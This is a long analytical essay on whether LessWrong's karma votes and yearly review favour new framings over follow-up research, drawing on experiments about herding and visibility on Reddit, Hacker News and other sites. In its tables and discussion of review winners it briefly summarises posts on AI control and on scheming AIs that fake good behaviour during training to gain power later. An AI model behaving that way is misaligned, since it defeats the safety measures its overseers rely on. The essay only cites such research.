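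The defender is right that late evidence doesn't make a theory false. But then success in the meantime isn't evidence for it either, so readers have to judge it almost entirely by its arguments. Even a sympathetic reader can find that frustrating. One reviewer in *Reviews (All Years)* thought that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their published dialogues with other researchers, had made important arguments about why alignment is hard, but found the nature of the argument "kind of closed off".

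Someone who had recently argued with Turner about deceptive AI offered a gentler explanation of why comments might not change minds. Both of them had thought about the subject for a long time, so neither should expect a short comment thread to change the other's view. After thinking about this for a year, Turner rejected it as a comforting excuse, citing several times when Turner had quickly changed position on questions after considering them for months or years.

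## How posts fare when users vote again after a year

Most comments and votes arrive within days of a post, but LessWrong also asks its users to judge old posts again. Each winter they nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote on which were most valuable. LessWrong compares this yearly review to peer review and says the delay gives hype time to fade and flaws to surface. If readers upvote new framings in the first week mostly because they're exciting, those framings should do worse in the second vote.

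The team argues every year about whether the review is worth the time. RobertM, who announced the latest completed one in *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), is among the more skeptical members but concluded that it is. RobertM argued that people on LessWrong mostly discuss questions that no quick experiment can settle, so they need another way to check whether the ideas that excited people still make sense.

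### From nomination to the final vote

The review usually runs through December and January, and the team publishes the results in early February. The review that began on December 1, 2025 covered posts from 2024, which were then 11 to 23 months old.

For the first two weeks, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month-long discussion phase, when users write reviews, special comments that evaluate a post. Posts with at least one review reach the final vote, which lasts another two weeks. The voting page makes people at least skim a post's reviews before they finalize their vote on it. The Effective Altruism Forum borrowed this process, and *Decade Review Update*, a notice to that forum's users, explained that written reviews were required because posts might otherwise do well just because of their original karma.

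| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Got a review and a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |
| People who voted | 408 | 363 |
| People who voted on at least six posts | 161 | 135 |

A voter has 500 points to spend. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, a vote of strength 4 costs 10, and a vote of strength 9 costs 45. These prices fit the formula

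cost = s(s + 1) / 2

where s is the strength, so each extra unit of strength costs one point more than the unit before it. For 90 points, a voter can give two posts a 9, which adds 18 in total, or nine posts a 4, which adds 36. This is a form of quadratic voting, and it encourages people to save their strongest votes for the posts they care about most.

Stronger votes use more points, but this can't matter much to most voters. A voter can give eleven posts a 9 without exceeding the 500-point limit, and about 63 percent of the people who voted on 2024's posts voted on fewer than six, which uses at most 225 points. One user complained that only very active users could use all 500 points, which gave them extra influence.

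The team also weights the votes. It used to count votes from users with at least 1,000 karma three times as much as other votes. Since the review of 2023's posts, it has multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote weight on the site. According to Raemon's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), most longtime users have a multiplier of about 8 or 9, and a few have 14. The users whose votes count most in the review are therefore the same ones whose votes counted most when the posts were new, so the review isn't fully independent of the original voting.

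*Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) introduced a page that gives the top 50 posts a permanent place and sorts them into six "books", one of them on technical AI safety. For the first three reviews, the team printed physical books. Reviewers can also win prizes for evaluating other people's ideas. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* listed 31 reviews for prizes of $50 to $200.

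### What a year's delay might change

Someone who votes on a new post is partly guessing how useful it will be, but a year later some voters know. In an announcement to reviewers, RobertM wrote that it isn't very useful to call a post great or overrated, and much more useful to report having sent it to about seven people and seen it help them understand something. A framing that sounded good but that nobody used should do badly by this standard. Technical follow-up work could do better than it did the first time, because readers who needed an evening to work through the code have had a year to do so.

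Users have thousands of posts to choose from, and they nominate the ones they remember. Saying "mesa-optimizer" every week reminds an alignment researcher of the post that introduced the word, but hardly anyone has reason to think of a replication that often. Once everybody accepts a correction, it may also look too obvious to deserve a prize.

RobertM argued for the review partly because a reader may rely on a concept from a post, a mental "gadget" for understanding the world, and wrongly assume that everyone else has it too. The review lets people find out whether others have it. That's a sensible reason to hold a review, but it encourages people to think first of posts that gave them a new concept.

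A framing that caught on could do well in the review because it is useful or because voters remember it, so we can't tell from its success which of these they rewarded. A better test would be work that people rely on but that has no catchy name, such as a better way of training sparse autoencoders. If people vote on usefulness, such work should rank higher in the review than it did by its original karma, but if they vote from memory, it probably won't be nominated.

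Well-known authors may also have a bigger advantage than they once did. In the first review, the team hid authors' names and put the posts in random order. Raemon (2024) wrote in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* that the team had mostly moved away from this, and wondered whether hiding the names was still worth it.

### Karma and votes in the first review

The first review considered about 1,500 posts from 2018, of which about 75 reached the final vote. The team published a spreadsheet with each finalist's karma and review votes, and users calculated a correlation of 0.355 between the two. Leaving out one post that voters had heavily downvoted because of its author raised the correlation to 0.425. The correlation between karma and finishing place was slightly stronger, at −0.46 (negative because the best place has the lowest number).

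A correlation of 1 would mean that review votes rose in a perfectly straight line with karma, and 0 would mean that they had no straight-line relation. At 0.425, karma accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in review votes (0.425 squared), or 13 percent with the downvoted post included. If both scores roughly follow bell curves, then in a random pair of finalists, the one with more karma would also have more review votes about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation is imprecise because it comes from only about 75 posts, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.60.

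The calculation covers only the finalists, so it may understate how much karma mattered. Suppose all 75 finalists came from the 300 posts with the most karma, and voters then ranked them at random. The correlation between karma and rank among the finalists would be about zero, even though lower karma had kept the other 1,200 posts from becoming finalists.

The users who plotted the data also disagreed about its shape. One thought the relation looked linear up to about 150 karma and unclear above that. Another looked at the plot by finishing place and thought the correlation held throughout, except for three massive outliers at the top of the rankings. Probably few posts had more than 150 karma, so the change above that point could easily be chance.

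If the change is real, one of several possible explanations is herding, where people upvote a post because others have. The user who noticed the change took it as weak evidence of this. If a post's last hundred points came from herding, they wouldn't reflect its quality, and people who reconsidered the post a year later would have no reason to rate it as highly.

The same user mentioned exposure as another possible explanation. Higher karma keeps a post on the front page longer, where more readers can vote on it, so its score can end up much higher than its quality warrants even if every reader votes independently. Exposure and herding would produce much the same plot.

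Someone else suggested that the old voting rule explains the pattern. Until mid-2018, every vote counted at the voter's full strength, so a veteran who mildly liked a post gave it as many points as one who loved it. That would have inflated the scores of posts that many people liked but few thought important. If this explanation is right, the pattern should appear only in the earlier 2018 posts. That would be easy to check, but nobody in the discussion reported doing so.

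Exposure affects the review vote too, but here it raises the correlation with karma. People mostly vote on posts they have read, and more people have read the high-karma ones, so a post's review total, like its karma, partly measures how many people read it. Comparing karma with the average vote per voter instead of the total would remove most of this effect. In the ballots from 2024, a typical voter judged fewer than six of about 200 finalists, which suggests that the effect of exposure is still large.

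The 2018 figure isn't the correlation between karma and quality, because the review vote also measures popularity, though among better-informed voters. Nobody sorted the finalists into framings and follow-up work, so the figure also can't show which kind gained.

### Karma and votes in later reviews

Nobody seems to have published the same correlation for any later review. The results do allow a few narrower comparisons.

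In the review of 2020's posts, voters as a whole overwhelmingly favored microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid from everyday activities. Users with at least 1,000 karma favored Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, which uses the computing power that training might require to estimate when AI could transform the world. The report also won by a wide margin among people with Alignment Forum votes. Each group preferred the post closer to its own concerns, as the audience explanation would predict. But the two groups agreed almost completely on which posts belonged in the top ten, so weighting the votes differently would have changed little except first place.

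For 2022, the nomination votes in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* were close to the karma order. Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" came first, "Simulators" third, Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky fourth and TurnTrout's essay on reward fifth. These four were in the same order by karma at about that time, except that voters ranked "Simulators", a new framing, above Christiano's reply, a piece of follow-up work with about 250 more points. The nomination votes came before anyone had written reviews for that round, and the final order may have differed.

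Karma and the review diverged much more for 2024. In GreaterWrong's list of that year's posts, the highest scores belong to a fundraiser for the organization that runs LessWrong (612), an album of songs (590), an archive of OpenAI's emails (548) and a personal essay called "I would have shit in that alley, too" (494). At most one of these four was in the provisional top 50 released with *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review*. Voters evidently took seriously the request to reward intellectual contributions, but this moved attention away from announcements and entertainment, which are neither framings nor follow-up work.

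Anyone could calculate a correlation for later years by combining the published review results with the May 2026 crawl of LessWrong. But winning a review brings a post new readers, who may upvote it, so the crawl's karma for posts from 2024 or earlier is partly a result of the review. The karma for 2025 posts doesn't have this problem, because the crawl took place before those posts were reviewed. If their review followed the usual calendar, it began around the start of December 2026 and will have results in February 2027. With about 200 finalists, it would also give a more precise answer than the 2018 data.

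### Sorting the winners

The table sorts the AI posts that placed in the top 13 of the 2022 nominations or the top 30 of the final vote on 2023's posts. Each post's place is in brackets.

| | Posts from 2022, after nominations | Posts from 2023, final vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New framing | "Death With Dignity" (2), "Simulators" (3), "Reward is not the optimization target" (5), "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects" (6) | "AI Control" (1), "Model Organisms of Misalignment" (16), "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector" (18), "Deep Deceptiveness" (22) |
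| Follow-up work | "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (4), "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (12) | "What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds" (12), "Natural Abstractions" (14), "Alignment Implications of LLM Successes" (15), "Natural Latents" (17), "Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment" (24), "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" (26), "Scheming AIs" (28) |
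| Neither, or hard to sort | "List of Lethalities" (1), "Let's think about slowing down AI" (9), a short story (10) | A public statement on extinction risk (5), "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough" (6), "AI Timelines" (9), "SolidGoldMagikarp" (19), "Predictable updating about AI risk" (29), a short story (30) |

Framings lead four to two among the 2022 posts, and follow-up work leads seven to four among the 2023 posts. Several of these posts could have been classified differently. "AI Control" asks how developers could safely use an AI that may be trying to subvert their safety measures, but it also tests some answers on programming tasks. "Natural Latents" develops the mathematics of Wentworth's natural abstraction program, but one could call a natural latent a new concept. The post on Davidad's plan explains somebody else's proposal without testing it. Moving "Natural Latents" to the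 first row and the Davidad post to the third would give five framings and five follow-ups for 2023.

Still, the 2023 results suggest that users a year later also remember posts that take up other people's ideas, not only posts that named something. "Natural Abstractions", the long critical review of Wentworth's work, finished three places above Wentworth's own "Natural Latents". "Scheming AIs" is a report on an older worry, that an AI might fake good behavior during training to gain power later. "Alignment Implications of LLM Successes" is a dialogue about whether the success of language models undermines earlier arguments that alignment is hard.

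They are also mostly broad arguments or summaries, which many readers can judge. Narrower checks finished lower. A post showing where the performance of one method for finding a language model's beliefs comes from was 64th. A post noting an error in one of Yudkowsky's books was 113th, and "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" was 127th. Even 127th is in about the top 2 percent of everything posted that year, and the check on the method finished ten places ahead of "Towards Monosemanticity", a well-known paper on using sparse autoencoders to find features in a language model. But the site's winners' page shows only the top 50, so none of these posts appears there.

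Joe Carlsmith took first place for 2024 and had six posts in the top 50, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026). In the provisional results, before the month of reviews and the final vote, a post by Ryan Greenblatt was first and one by Carlsmith second, and Carlsmith had five posts in the top 50.

Review results can differ greatly from the karma ranking, as the 2018 correlation and the missing 2024 hits both show. But it isn't established whether the review shifts the ranking toward framings or follow-up work. The one shift in the 2022 nominations favored a framing. The 2023 results look good for follow-up work, but determining whether it gained anything would require knowing the winners' karma before the review and how many posts of each kind people wrote that year.

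### Criticism inside the review

A critical review is a form of follow-up work, and the review process makes it more visible than most comments. If a post wins and a critical review of it has at least 10 karma, the site shows a line from that review wherever it features the post. "AI Control" won the review of 2023's posts despite John Wentworth's "The Case Against AI Control Research", which Raemon said had changed their worldview most directly of any review that year. The winners' page now shows a line of Wentworth's objection next to the post.

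The rules discourage some critics, however. A post needs a review to reach the final vote, and a negative review counts. One user pointed out that anyone who thinks an unreviewed post is undeserving is better off saying nothing, or waiting until somebody else reviews it. The user suggested letting people flag a review as critical so that it wouldn't help the post advance. Someone replied that a new review also puts the post back on the front page, where people who liked it are reminded to vote for it.

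In January 2026, the team extended the discussion phase because the leading posts weren't being evaluated thoroughly enough, and it asked particularly for critical reviews of the top 10 or 15.

Another user doubted that a contest for the best posts could expose bad ideas, and proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that readers had loved but that turned out to be false or badly confused. Someone replied that people could already make such a list by taking the highly upvoted posts and removing those that did well in the review. For 2024, that list would start with a fundraiser and an album of songs. A post can end up on it because voters found it wrong, because they forgot it, or because it never tried to make an intellectual contribution, and the vote totals don't distinguish these reasons. The reply also conceded that an obvious fad won't get a thorough review, so a framing can disappear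 from the site's canon without anyone writing down what was wrong with it.

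## Studies of voting on Reddit, Hacker News and similar sites

The review votes for 2018's posts don't show whether the highest karma scores came from herding or from longer exposure on the front page. Studies of larger sites have made more progress on this question, because researchers there can collect huge numbers of votes or cast some themselves. None of these studies compared new framings with follow-up work, but they show how much a post's score can differ from the opinions readers would have formed independently. A few also measured how voters treat repetition and novelty.

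### A random first vote

A comment with a high score may attract upvotes because of the score or because it's a good comment. To separate these causes, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on an unnamed news site. They randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to get an upvote, a downvote or no vote from them. The comments in each group should have been about equally good, so any later difference between the groups came from the vote they added.

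The first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it. If 5 in 100 people would have upvoted the comment anyway, 6.6 in 100 would upvote it after a planted upvote. These comments' final ratings were 25 percent higher on average, and MIT News reported that they were 30 percent more likely to get a very high rating. A planted downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who apparently thought it was unfair, and the two roughly canceled out.

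The site didn't sort comments by popularity, as a LessWrong user pointed out in *Meta*, a post on what the experiment meant for karma. A planted upvote therefore couldn't move a comment up the page. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, also reported little evidence that planted upvotes drew in a more generous set of voters. The planted votes got more people to vote, but the same groups of users also gave a larger share of upvotes than they otherwise would have, which is herding in the strict sense.

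The researchers found herding on politics, business, and culture and society, but detected none on economics, IT, general news or "fun". Each topic had only part of the sample, so the study could have missed modest herding in the last four. An economist who commented on the results wondered whether people herd more on subjective questions. If they do, an early upvote might help a new framing more than it helps an experiment with a clear numerical result, but nobody has tested this.

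In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Reddit users submit links and text to thousands of topic communities called subreddits and vote on each other's submissions. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program picked the newest post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. Another program did the same with the newest comment on a fast-rising post. Four days later, the researchers recorded the final scores and subtracted their own votes.

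| | Sample | Planted upvote | Planted downvote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments on the unnamed news site | 101,281 | +25% | No clear change |
| Reddit posts | 93,019 | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments | 96,486 | No clear change | −37% |

(The percentages are changes in the average final score. A few enormous scores dominate Reddit's averages, and tests that compare whole distributions did find that upvoted comments did somewhat better.)

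Reddit ranks posts by votes and age, so a planted upvote also moved the post up the list. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the 11 percent increase to this extra visibility, though they didn't measure it. They explain the large drop for comments similarly. Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread a single downvote could hide a new comment. The Reddit experiment is therefore mostly evidence about exposure, unlike the one on the unnamed site, which is mostly evidence about herding. LessWrong shows scores and uses them to rank posts, so both effects could occur there.

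The extra vote didn't help most posts. Half of them finished with 2 points or fewer whatever the researchers did, but a planted upvote made a post 24.6 percent more likely to reach 2,000 points. An early vote seems to help mainly posts that could have become popular without it.

Effects of 11 and 25 percent are far too small to explain the larger gaps between well-known framings and their follow-ups on LessWrong. For instance, Wentworth's announcement of the natural abstraction project has four times as many points as the technical post that came nine days later. But the planted lead was only one vote, and real leads can grow much larger.

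*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) describes an older experiment, MusicLab, which split a music site's visitors among nine separate "worlds". Eight of them each had their own download counts and their own ranking of the same unknown songs. In the ninth, visitors saw the songs in random order without counts. The most downloaded songs in one world were relatively neglected in another. Only the best and worst songs were about as popular in one world as in the others.

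If LessWrong's 2022 could be rerun eight times, Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" would probably come near the top each time, but a decent post that got 60 points might get 20 in one run and 150 in another. A later analysis of the MusicLab data found that download counts influenced which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If LessWrong readers behave the same way, a visible score mostly affects which posts they open and has less influence on what they think afterwards.

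### Planted comments on LessWrong

LessWrong seems to have had only one, tiny experiment of this kind. In 2012, a user noticed that the first comment on many top-scoring posts began with "upvoted", and suspected that these comments were bringing in votes. Another user replied that a post people love would produce both the comment and the high score. In *LW anchoring experiment*, gwern tested whether such comments affected votes. Whenever gwern or another volunteer published a post, the author flipped a coin to decide whether to leave a comment beginning with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" from a second account, followed by a stock reason such as "not very interesting". The second account didn't vote on the post. gwern recorded the post's karma 30 days later.

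The experiment was supposed to last a year, but gwern got bored with it by September and ended up with 17 posts:

| First comment | Posts | Mean karma | Median karma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Downvoted" | 9 | 20.8 | 19 |
| "Upvoted" | 8 | 44 | 35.5 |
| "Upvoted", without the highest-scoring post | 7 | 33.1 | 22 |

Praise appears to have doubled the average score, but much of the difference comes from one post with 120 points. Without that post, the medians are 3 points apart.

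The statistical tests give different results because they make different assumptions. gwern's first analysis assumed that scores roughly follow a bell curve, but they clearly don't. Another used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the scores equals their mean, and it put the probability of chance alone producing such a difference at less than one in a quadrillion. But the variance was about 7 times the mean in one group and 29 times in the other, so the model treated ordinary scatter as an effect. A test that uses only the order of the scores needs neither assumption. It gave a p-value of 0.11, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine. Without the top post, the p-value was 0.20, or about one time in five.

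gwern still counted the result as some evidence of an effect, since a study this small could hardly have reached the usual threshold. That's fair, but it also means the experiment couldn't settle much. With 17 such scattered scores, a comment would have to multiply a post's karma by roughly 2.5 for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. On the unnamed news site, an actual upvote multiplied ratings by only 1.25.

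The scores of the planted comments are more informative. The "Downvoted" comments averaged about −6 and the "Upvoted" ones about 0, though both were equally empty. gwern concluded that LessWrong is hostile to poorly argued criticism but not to fluffy praise. Such hostility could discourage readers from mentioning a brief doubt, but the scores don't show how users treat a careful critique, since none of the planted comments contained one.

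### Separating appeal from visibility

The experiments show that luck affects scores, but not how much of a typical score is due to luck. Stoddard estimated that share for Reddit and Hacker News from ordinary votes, recording each article's votes and position every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014.

Hacker News divides its ranking into pages of 30 articles. Stoddard looked at articles that entered the ranking with exactly 3 votes, within half an hour of submission. Whether they started on the first or second page depended on what else people had submitted around then. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second.

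Suppose two such articles enter the ranking together, A in position 30, at the bottom of the first page, and B in position 31, at the top of the second. In the next ten minutes, A gets 4 votes and B gets 1. Because articles move up and down the ranking, one can measure the effect of position by comparing the votes that the same article gets in different positions. If articles typically get ten times as many votes in position 30 as in position 31, then B would be expected to get 10 votes in position 30, where A got 4, so B is 10 / 4 = 2.5 times as appealing as A.

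Stoddard's model, a Poisson regression, makes this kind of comparison for all the articles at once:

expected votes = exp(position + appeal + a × age + b × log(score))

Each position and each article's appeal has its own number. The third term accounts for articles getting fewer votes as they age. If B were three hours older than A, and votes halved every three hours, B's vote would count double and B would be 5 times as appealing. The last term accounts for herding by letting the displayed score affect later votes. Stoddard dropped it for two of the five subreddits because it gave implausible results. As a check, Stoddard used only the eight MusicLab worlds with visible download counts to predict the ninth. The predictions were too low overall but closely matched the songs' relative popularity.

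Articles' popularity correlated with their estimated appeal more strongly than Stoddard had expected. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both measures put the articles in the same order, was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the five subreddits. Articles with similar appeal often finished with very different scores, but mediocre ones rarely became hits.

These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Stoddard estimated appeal from the same votes that make up the final score. An article that happened to get a few extra votes would look both more popular and more appealing. The study also leaves out articles that disappeared before the model had enough data. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News in those two weeks, and only about 1,500 made it into the main ranking.

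Stoddard defines an article's quality as the score it would get if equal numbers of people saw every article and nobody saw the scores. This definition matters most for the dispute about LessWrong, because it measures appeal to voters, not truth or usefulness. If LessWrong readers liked new framings more than equally useful follow-up work, the model would rate the framings as higher quality, and karma would correlate strongly with quality. A high correlation would therefore show that herding and exposure weren't distorting the scores much, but not that voters were unbiased. The correlation of about 0.4 between karma and review votes for 2018's posts is lower, but it compares karma with a second judgment a year later, which is closer to what the critics care about.

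Visibility affects comments too. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that the earliest comments in online mental health communities tended to be worse but got more upvotes. Their share of upvotes was even larger than in the paper's simulation, where voters arrived at a steady rate and picked at random from the comments already there. Late corrections on LessWrong are probably at a similar disadvantage to earlier comments.

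### Good links that nobody noticed

More than half of all Reddit posts get essentially no votes (Olson 2015, *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*). Many of them presumably deserve to be ignored, but Eric Gilbert found that on r/pics, a large subreddit for pictures, users had overlooked 52 percent of the most popular links the first time somebody submitted them. He checked because students in his online communities course at Georgia Tech had complained that links they shared went nowhere, then succeeded when someone else posted them.

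Gilbert's 52 percent counts only links that eventually succeeded, so it can understate the share of good links that voters miss the first time. The two figures would be the same if people resubmitted every good link until it succeeded. If only half of the missed links later succeeded, voters would have to miss about 68 percent of good links the first time to produce Gilbert's figure. (Out of 100 good links, 32 would succeed at once and 34 of the other 68 would succeed later, so 34 of the 66 successful links, or 52 percent, would have been missed at first.) Leaving out links that never succeeded creates a survivorship bias, which also affects lists of famous LessWrong posts.

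Gilbert suggested several causes to Nieman Lab, including the time of day, the choice of subreddit and the title. Most resubmitted links had a new title, but it usually kept most of the old words, so any effect of the title must be subtle. Reddit's general manager thought 52 percent was a bit high but wasn't worried, because the site exists for readers rather than submitters, and a link that becomes popular on its third submission still reaches them. He thought truly remarkable material had no trouble becoming popular.

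Stoddard found some support for this view in 61,110 YouTube videos that people submitted to r/videos in 2012. Videos with over a million YouTube views averaged 3.6 submissions, compared with 1.5 for all videos. Only 59 percent of the widely watched videos that became popular on Reddit did so on the first submission, and the rest became popular only after someone resubmitted them. Stoddard's high correlations and Gilbert's 52 percent are therefore compatible, because votes rank articles fairly well once people have noticed them, but getting noticed depends much more on luck.

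LessWrong has no comparable habit of reposting. A technical follow-up that appears on a busy day has to rely on links, the recommender or the yearly review for a second chance. The nearest equivalent to a repost is probably a clearer restatement of an old idea, and TurnTrout's essay on reward may be an example. If so, some popular framings that seem new are old ideas posted again under better titles.

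### The penalty for repetition

If voters get bored with things they have seen before, this should show up most clearly when somebody posts exactly the same thing again. Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *What's in a name?*, collected 132,307 Reddit submissions of just 16,736 images, so each image appeared about eight times, usually with different titles and often in different subreddits. They divided each submission's score by the average for that subreddit and time of day, then estimated how earlier appearances affected later ones. With one earlier appearance, their formula comes down to:

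expected score = β + φ × exp(−λ × earlier score / days since)

Here β is what the image can still earn when everyone has just seen it, φ is the extra it earns when it's fresh, and λ is the size of the penalty, which differs between subreddits. Take an image with β = 0.5 and φ = 1.5, which would get twice the average score on its first appearance. Suppose it actually got three times the average, and λ is 2. After two days, the image should get 0.5 + 1.5 × exp(−3), or about 0.57 times the average. After 60 days, it should get about 1.86 times the average, nearly as much as a new image. (These values are invented, but Lakkaraju and colleagues did find that the penalty fades with time.)

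The penalty is also larger in small subreddits after an image has succeeded in a large one, because many of their members have already seen it. A success in a small subreddit has less effect on large ones, where many members still haven't seen the image.

This study is the closest anyone has come to measuring a penalty for repetition, but it covers reposted pictures, which differ from follow-up research in two ways. A reposted picture adds nothing new, whereas readers learn something from a failed replication. Having seen the original also makes a repost less enjoyable, but it may be the only reason a reader can understand a replication. The study therefore measures the boredom that familiarity causes but none of its benefits.

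If boredom hurts follow-ups on LessWrong, those that appear within weeks of a popular original should do worse than similar ones that appear a year later. Wentworth's two follow-ups from 2021 fit this pattern, but the earlier one was also much more technical, so they are very weak evidence.

The results on titles are more relevant to the complaint about catchy names. A title that closely reused the wording of earlier submissions was a strong sign that an image would do badly, but a highly original title was no particular advantage. In most subreddits, the most successful titles used some of the community's vocabulary but not too much. Perhaps a LessWrong post does best when it introduces one new term in otherwise familiar language, though nobody has tested this.

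Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested their model on Reddit. They posted 85 images twice, once with a title the model rated highly and once with one it rated poorly. The posts with "good" titles earned 10,959 points in total, about three times the 3,438 points earned by those with "bad" titles. The effect is less certain than this suggests, because the two posts of each image went to different subreddits and two of the well-titled posts reached Reddit's front page, where a single post can collect thousands of points. In the larger dataset, the image, subreddit and timing mattered considerably more than the title.

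### Studies that measure novelty

A few studies measure novelty directly. The most obviously relevant to AI research is *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It analyzed 13,388 papers from a page where users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, upvote new AI papers. A language model gave each paper about three topic labels. The median number of upvotes was twice as high for papers with the most unusual combinations of topics as for those with conventional combinations.

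For each pair of topics, the researchers compared how often the two appear together with how often they would by chance:

PMI = log₂ [P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))]

A paper's novelty is the average PMI of its pairs of topics, with the sign reversed. Reinforcement learning was a topic of 1,268 papers and large language models of 1,819, so about 172 papers would cover both by chance. The actual number is 215, which gives a PMI of about 0.3, so the pairing is slightly conventional.

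If a paper introduces two topics nobody else has written about, their labels always appear together, so their PMI is log₂ 13,388, or about 13.7, and the paper counts as extremely conventional. As published, the formula gives high novelty scores to unusual pairings of established topics and can give a truly new concept the lowest score. Follow-up work might also score high, for example if it tests an old idea from one area on systems from another.

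The comparison also doesn't control for the authors' fame, the date or how hard the paper is to read. Users had already picked these papers from a much larger set, so the data don't cover strange papers that nobody nominated. The comparison is reasonable evidence that AI researchers enjoy unexpected combinations, but weak evidence about new framings.

Other results are mostly consistent with this. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that papers mentioned on social media combine earlier knowledge in newer ways than papers in general do, and that the difference is larger when papers are weighted by audience size. However, people also share papers to complain about them, so mentions measure attention rather than approval. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018), a survey of research on the site, cites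 a study of 11 subreddits in which comments scored higher if they were novel, relevant and well timed. The commenter's reputation didn't raise scores and may have lowered them. But a comment can be novel in its thread without containing a new idea.

(There is even a result for machines. On a forum for AI agents, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) found that agents with more novel posts got replies more often than was usual for their community that week. It's a curious parallel, but it isn't evidence about human voters.)

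The best-controlled recent study, *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025), looked at accessibility instead. It started from 11 million posts in 100 subreddits from 2020 and compared posts from the same subreddit by people with similar histories, to find which features of the text made a post more likely to land in the top quarter by score. A typical step along the scale from narrow requests for help to posts that invite broad discussion raised the odds by 43 percent, and a similar step in readability raised them by 40 percent. For a post with a one in four chance of reaching the top quarter, either change would raise the chance to about 32 percent. Tentative language and lots of questions lowered the odds.

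New framings tend to be broad and readable, while tests and corrections tend to be narrow and full of qualifications, so these preferences alone could give framings an advantage even if readers had no taste for novelty. This fits well with the explanation that more people can judge a framing. LessWrong readers may not share all of these preferences, though. They may well penalize hedging less than Reddit users do, or even reward it. Goyal and colleagues also had to assume that nothing they couldn't observe, such as the author's skill, affected both the writing and the score, but people who write clearly probably also have better things to say.

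### What is different about LessWrong

One study followed 309 Reddit users for a year and found that they cast 73 percent of their votes on posts after seeing only the title, according to the survey by Medvedev and colleagues. People who vote on a long LessWrong essay have presumably read at least some of it, so herding may be weaker on LessWrong. LessWrong readers are also more expert on average than Reddit users, but experts can herd too, particularly if they know that the early votes probably came from people they respect.

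LessWrong's weighted votes could make herding stronger. Every vote on Reddit is worth one point, so a post needs votes from at least ten people to reach a score of 10. On LessWrong, a veteran author's automatic self-vote can be enough to give a post that score. If LessWrong readers react to scores as Reddit users do, they are partly reacting to who wrote the post.

LessWrong also has far fewer voters, which makes individual scores noisier. If people vote independently, a post that would typically get 100 upvotes will usually get 90 to 110 (within 10 percent), while one that would typically get 9 will usually get 6 to 12 (within 33 percent). Chance therefore has a proportionally larger effect on the score of a technical follow-up with a small audience, though it raises such scores about as often as it lowers them.

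Stoddard's results are particularly hard to apply to LessWrong. Stoddard studied only links to other sites, not posts whose text was on Reddit or Hacker News, while most LessWrong posts are essays on the site. Stoddard also ignored votes on articles more than 12 hours old. Nearly all the articles had received at least 90 percent of their votes by then, but LessWrong posts can keep collecting votes for years.

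None of these mechanisms favors new framings by itself, but herding can raise their scores if people judge them faster than corrections. Suppose a framing and a correction would each get 40 points if nobody could see the scores, and whichever gets the first upvote ends up with 25 percent more. If each is equally likely to get it, both average 45 points. If the framing gets it four times out of five because people judge it faster, framings average 48 points and corrections 42.

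The LessWrong team could measure herding directly by hiding the scores of a random half of new posts for the first day. TurnTrout has proposed a smaller version of this test for comments. Detecting a 25 percent effect would take about 380 posts in each half, as in the comparison of framings and follow-ups, or roughly four months of front-page posts at 2024's pace. Detecting an 11 percent effect, like the one on Reddit posts, would take about 1,700 in each half, or nearly a year and a half of posts.

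## Whether votes change what authors write

If LessWrong's voters gave new framings three times as many points as equally good follow-up work, follow-ups would get fewer readers, but researchers might still write just as many of them. The complaint that voting leaves alignment with too many ideas and too few tests is right only if authors notice the difference in points and change what they write because of it.

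Authors could respond to votes by posting more or less often, writing better or worse, or switching to a different kind of work. Only switching bears directly on the complaint, and there is much less research on it than on how often people post.

### How often people post

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, treated likes as a reward, like the food a rat gets for pressing a lever. They analyzed just over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. In their model, posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. A simplified version is

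cost = C / τ + R × τ

where τ is the time until the next post, C is how much effort posting takes, and R is the rate at which the person has been getting likes. The cost is lowest when τ = √(C / R), so somebody who starts getting likes at four times the old rate should wait half as long between posts.

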